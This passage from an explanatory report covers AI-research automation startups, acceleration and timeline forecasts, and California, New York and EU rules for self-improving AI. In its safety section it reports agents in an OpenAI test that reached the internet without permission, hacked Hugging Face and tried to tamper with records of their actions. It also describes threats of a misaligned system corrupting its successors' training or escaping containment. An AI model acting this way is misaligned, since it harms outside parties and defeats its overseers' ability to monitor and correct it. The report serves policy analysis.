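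If four-fifths of the researchers in the 5% example had come from large labs, the net addition would be only 1%. The pace would then rise by about 1.4% or 0.4%, depending on λ. It could even fall, since a researcher at a large lab can test a promising idea on far more chips. But people who leave take what they know with them, and a founder may be free to pursue an idea that a lab would not fund. The loss to the labs may also grow with automation, because an agent can replace a departing engineer's coding more easily than a research leader's judgement about what to try.

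Chips raise a similar problem. Recursive's contract with Amazon might pay for about 6,200 GPUs. The contract adds to AI research if those chips would otherwise have answered chatbot queries, but it mostly changes who does the research if another developer would have run experiments on them.

Over several years, spending by startups can pay for new factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues model this kind of loop, in which more capable AI brings in money that buys more computing power. They also note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In the short term, then, startups and labs are largely bidding for the same supply.

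### Pressure on the large labs

The startups could affect the pace of AI progress through competition, even if they discover very little. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI companies believe they are in a race and will fall behind if they do not hand research over to AI. A well-funded rival that promises to automate everything could strengthen that belief.

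But the large labs hardly needed startups to push them toward automating research. OpenAI announced its plan for an automated researcher in 2025, before most of these companies existed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of coding agents in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The tenth who use them most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The labs also compete with each other, and another lab with a leading model is a more immediate threat than a company of 20 people.

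Startups probably put pressure on the labs mainly by competing for staff. A lab that loses some of its automation experts may have to give the rest more chips and freedom to keep them.

### The chance of a different approach

A small company could also find something that the large labs have overlooked. Ineffable's bet on reinforcement learning is the clearest attempt. Patel reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since researchers had already worked out many of the ideas behind it. If so, persistent people or agents might find other combinations of known ideas that everyone has missed.

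If a startup had even a 1% chance of making such a discovery and bringing the whole field forward by two years, its expected contribution would be about a week, roughly the same as in the 5% example with λ at 0.4. A single success would advance the field far more than small gains in training speed would.

The chance is probably not much higher than that, because the large labs are also looking for new approaches, and the transformer itself came from Google. A discovery may also need a large training run to show its value, as many of the past gains did. In the tests described earlier, agents mostly recombined known techniques, so a radical idea would probably have to come from the startups' human researchers.

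### When acceleration would sustain itself

Contributions of a few days or weeks would matter more if AI progress were close to the point where it keeps accelerating without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies the strengths of three links in the feedback loop:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

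Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. On past trends, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, or 6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2.

For the middle link, each extra point on the index therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

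To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI made no difference to productivity in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. They then use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, which gives:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

Multiplying the three links gives the loop a strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what it needs.

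This result could easily be wrong in either direction. If researchers' labour accounts for only half of research effort and computing power for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles effort, and the strength falls to about 0.28. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the strength rises to about 1.2, above the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

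Better data would have to come mostly from the labs. Cunningham and colleagues want three things above all:

- how fast software efficiency is growing inside each lab
- how labs divide their research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI agents
- how much models contribute to research, for example the share of technical advances that came from AI.

They found no public figures for what labs spend on running agents for research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. It would help even if labs only surveyed their managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

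The startups could help test the middle link. Recursive or Weco could run its system on the same research tasks with two models ten points apart on the index, and measure how much more research it completes with the better one. To meet the threshold, agents using the better model would have to do as much research as about 4.7 times as many agents using the weaker one. The tasks would have to include judging ideas as well as tuning programs, or the result would be weak evidence about research as a whole.

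An acceleration could also be short-lived. AI may speed up one part of model development until another part holds it back. For example, if a kernel already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, agents can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms but more slowly at work that is harder to check, so faster AI research would not necessarily transform the rest of the economy at the same speed.

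### Forecasts after METR's report

In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how such a short period is possible. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace. If the pace doubled again each time the company made another two years' worth, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, and the whole series would fit into 12 months. But only one doubling has been observed, and later ones may need more progress than the first. Ord's point about the length of each round also applies, since a lab can't keep shortening its cycle if each improvement has to wait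 for a long training run.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, changed its forecasts even more visibly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their dates had moved only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

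By November 10, all the group's forecasters expected such a system in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
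| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so the agreement between these dates is less meaningful than it appears. If METR overestimated AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, several of the dates would shift together. The February date also comes from a model that, even in its most aggressive version, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Observing such an unlikely speed-up suggests that something in the model is wrong, and the group is still trying to find out what. It published quickly and warned that its modelling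 might contain errors.

Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, bases his argument more on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI struggled with school competitions. It has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours. Patel argues that this ability suits AI research even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while an AI lab mainly wants to know whether a method improves its models.

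The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof step by step, while a lab may need an expensive training run to find out whether a method works at full size. Agents can't try ideas as freely when each test uses thousands of chips.

Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

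Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the study of computer chess described earlier, expects much slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that better software alone sets off a rapid acceleration within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that AI will help with research, but doesn't see enough evidence that a fixed stock of chips and data could support improvement by many orders of magnitude. That doubt is reasonable, since METR measured one doubling at a company whose stock of chips was still growing.

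These forecasts depend mainly on what happens inside the large labs. The few weeks that startups might add are tiny compared with the 13 years between 2027 and Erdil's date of 2040.

### One lab ahead, or many together

The startups may have more influence on who takes part in a takeoff than on when it begins. If one lab automates research before the others and keeps the results to itself, even a short lead in time could become a very large lead in capability. For example, if progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be equivalent to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The lab's nearest rival may reach the same point three months later, but by then the leader will have better models.

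Current practice makes this outcome more likely. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in early 2026 that AI research would be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors". The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more computing power.

Secrets may not last, though, because employees can take what they know to new jobs. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. Anyone who obtained the recipe would still need enough chips to use it.

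In a widespread takeoff, many organisations would have similar research agents and learn from each other's results, which could speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares a group of secretive labs with an open network whose members put in 20% less effort but share much more. In its simulations, the labs take 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the open network takes 2.8 years. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper assumes that sharing works well, but they show that spreading the technology more widely would not necessarily slow progress.

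Publishing a method doesn't by itself narrow the gap between companies. If everyone's training becomes 10% cheaper, a lab with ten times as many chips as a startup can still do ten times as much training. If the method works better at large scale, the lab gains more. Outsiders would catch up faster if they could buy something that only the labs have now, such as a good platform for running research agents. Mirendil's plan to sell Lor therefore does more to promote a widespread takeoff than Recursive's release of its benchmark files. Weco already sells its engine to companies without their own research lab.

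Other choices could instead concentrate the benefits in a few companies. Recursive gives Flint away, but has so far used the Eureka Machine for its own research. If that system became much better than anything on sale, keeping it private would give Recursive a lead, although the company would need far more chips to make full use of it. Discovery Loop shares its early results with only a few partners. If one of them were a large lab, the benefits would go first to a company that was already ahead. Selling any of these startups to a large lab would have the same effect and also remove an independent supplier.

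The labs' decisions probably matter more. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, even though it rates the model "High" for its ability to help AI improve itself. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), no released model had received that rating before. If the labs keep selling models this capable and let customers use them for AI research, many groups could automate their research at about the same time. If the labs keep their best models to themselves, startups can still spread good tools and methods, but their customers will have to use them with weaker agents.

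## Safety and oversight at small companies

As good research agents spread, more companies have to keep them under control. When agents do most of the research, people have fewer chances to notice faults and may eventually lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the computers meant to contain it.

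Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose an agent writes a training-data filter that wrongly removes most reports of failed experiments. The next model learns from the filtered data, becomes too confident in its own ideas and helps write the next filter. If agents also wrote the tests for the filter, several models may be trained before a person looks at it.

Agents can also go far beyond their task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor such tests.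 According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks.

OpenAI has thousands of staff, while a startup may have 30 or 40. If 1,000 agents each produced one log a day and each log took a person 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take 333 hours a day, or the full working day of about 42 people. That is nearly the entire staff of Discovery Loop, which plans to run thousands of experiments at once. Such a company has to sample the logs or have other AI systems read them, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. The person who checks an agent's work at a small company may also depend on its success.

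A startup's size also limits the damage it can do, since it has fewer chips and its own models are usually weaker. If it rents a model, the model's developer has already tested that model and may notice suspicious requests. But the developer has not tested the model inside the startup's harness, and a developer can't see how the startup uses an open model on its own chips.

### What the startups have described

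The startups have described several useful controls, including Recursive's checks for reward hacks, Weco's private grades and Mirendil's tools for watching and stopping agents. Discovery Loop's directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, but that purpose is to speed up science.

Most of these controls protect the quality of the research. A safety policy would also specify which results should make the company pause its agents, who can order a pause against the chief executive's wishes, which networks the agents may reach, and whom the company tells if one escapes. Weco could base such a policy on a scale it already has. For example, it could promise to get an outside review before any further run if a rewritten agent proved clearly better at improving agents.

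Recursive's co-founder Jeff Clune co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which urges governments to find out more about automated research inside AI companies. The paper lists Clune under the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, but lists Jakub Pachocki under OpenAI and Jack Clark under Anthropic. It does not commit Recursive to anything, but the company could follow the paper's advice without waiting for a law.

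### What a "High" rating means for OpenAI

OpenAI has a more formal system. It rates its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to apply stronger security controls.

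A model could reach the next level, Critical, by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, serves a similar purpose.

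OpenAI wrote these rules and judges its own models, which is a serious weakness. But California requires a developer of its size to publish such a framework and follow it, so OpenAI can be fined for ignoring its rules. A startup that rents Astra gets much of the same research ability but can choose whether to have comparable rules.

### Which laws reach a startup

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first American state law of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to check them.

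Under the law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It must then publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework and assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally.

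New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower limit. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

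The table includes two California bills from December 2026, AB 1 and SB 27.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size for the strictest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | 10^25 | None | In force; the code is voluntary |
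| AB 1 (California) | 10^25 | Over $100 million a year on frontier research | Introduced December 7 |
| SB 27 (California) | 10^25 | Over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Introduced December 7 |

A rough calculation converts these limits into money. Suppose a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour:

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.44 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour

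10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours, or about $174 million

10^25 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours, or about $17 million

Newer chips do more work for the same money, so the true costs could be half as high or less. Mirendil-Base cost less than $10 million in total, which would pay for at most about 6 × 10^24 operations on these assumptions, so it was almost certainly below California's current limit and probably below the EU's. Flint, a much smaller model with 2.5 billion active parameters, would have taken about 3 × 10^23 operations to train on, say, 20 trillion tokens of text. Recursive's contract with Amazon could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, but that run would use more than 40% of the contract.

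### A company below every threshold

A hypothetical company has 30 staff, $5 million in revenue and $300 million from investors. It runs 2,000 agents on a rented model. The agents write training code and test it on small models, and they have found a method that halves the cost of training. The largest model the company has trained took 3 × 10^24 operations.

The company has no duties under SB 53 because it has never trained a frontier model. This is true no matter how many agents it runs or how strong a model it rents. The RAISE Act excludes it for the same reason. If it sold its own model in Europe, it might have to supply technical documents and a summary of the training data, but the code's safety chapter would not apply unless the European Commission decided that the model posed a systemic risk.

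If some of the startup's agents broke into another company's servers, ordinary laws on hacking and data protection would still apply. But the startup would not have to report the break-in to California as an AI safety incident, even though OpenAI might have to report the same behaviour.

If the company spent half its money on a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations, which newer chips might make possible, it would become a frontier developer and have to report critical incidents. It still would not need a safety framework, because its revenue is only $5 million. Revenue is a poor measure of risk for this kind of company, because a research startup can spend hundreds of millions of dollars for years before it sells anything.

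These thresholds make sense if the main danger comes from releasing a very large model, but they miss a company whose most powerful system is a harness around another company's model. Chan and colleagues find gaps even for the large labs, because existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside a company or do not specify what the company should measure.

### Newsom's plan and the December bills

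On November 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that directly address self-improving AI. They include mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026).

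The governor's office says the standards should bind all AI companies, which would include startups. But it defines recursive self-improvement much more narrowly, as a model that can design its own successor "without human input". None of the startups has shown a model that can do this. If a state law used this definition, a company could avoid the cap by having one person approve each new model, as Mirendil's researcher already does.

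The recommendations are not law. Newsom leaves office in January, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lawmakers introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on December 7, and Mowshowitz says in *RTFB* (2026) that the two bills implement the recommendations and sometimes go further. Congress could still override them. A draft federal law would block state rules on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody had formally introduced it.

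AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and the state would place evaluators inside the larger companies. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

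The bill also measures a company's size by what it spends on research instead of what it earns, which is a much better measure for startups. If Mirendil spent its $1.2 billion evenly over three years, that would be $400 million a year, four times the bill's threshold for the strictest duties. Its two larger models may well pass 10^25 operations. Mirendil could therefore come under the bill's full rules if enough of its spending counted as frontier research. Recursive and Weco would remain outside as long as they trained only small models.

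SB 27 would slow research down directly. From April 2027, the largest developers could use only a set share of their computing power for frontier research. They would also have to wait after finishing a model before using it to automate that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

The wait that SB 27 would impose on large labs could make startups more important. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but point out that startups could use a large lab's new model for AI research immediately. If the wait were three months, a startup could rent the model on the day of release and use it for three months before the lab's own researchers could, reversing the advantage labs now have from using their models first. The lab might later buy the startup's discoveries, or the startup itself, and get much of the research the law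 was meant to delay. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, consider this a secondary concern. It would matter more if the startups' agents worked as well as the companies hope.

Lawmakers could not simply extend the cap to startups. A large lab uses many of its chips to serve customers, so it can keep research to, for example, 40% of its computing. Recursive has few customers, so the same limit might leave more than half of its chips idle. A limit on the total computing used for automated research would be a more sensible rule for both.

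### Reports, audits and their costs

Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. These would include the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of efficiency gains, how a company divides its research spending, and incidents involving internal systems. Companies would also describe how they supervise agents and how they decide to give them more responsibility.

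Independent auditors might also test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as government inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest rules for companies whose AI systems are among the best at AI research or exceed a set level of ability. These rules could apply to a startup that never trains a large model, provided the test covered the whole system, including the harness and any rented model.

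Such a test need not cost much. In TasteVal, the comparison of models with human experts described earlier, a run by the best model cost about $282, so three runs on each of the eight tasks would cost about $6,800. The auditor could then do a full audit only if the system scored above the limit. But a company might deliberately submit a weak version of its system, so the auditor would need to choose some of the versions to test from the company's records.

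A full audit would be expensive for some small firms. Two resident evaluators at $300,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, which is 7.5% of all the money Weco has raised but 0.05% of what Discovery Loop has raised. The state could pay for audits of poorly funded companies, or base the fee on research spending. Staff numbers would be a bad basis for the fee, since these companies intend to do a lot with few people.

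High compliance costs could also protect the large labs from competition. Mowshowitz expects critics to raise this objection to the California bills, and replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs and so would put those labs at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for startups well below the bills' limits. But a startup about to cross a limit might keep its models small or sell itself to a lab that already has a compliance department. Duties that increase gradually with spending and model ability would weaken the incentive to do either.

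Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing research at every company except one that it favours. The risk is greater when officials can change the rules quickly, and SB 27 would let California's emergency services office adjust its limits every quarter. But fixed limits could soon be out of date. A legislature could allow the adjustments but require the office to publish its reasons, apply the same formula to every company and defend its orders in court within days.
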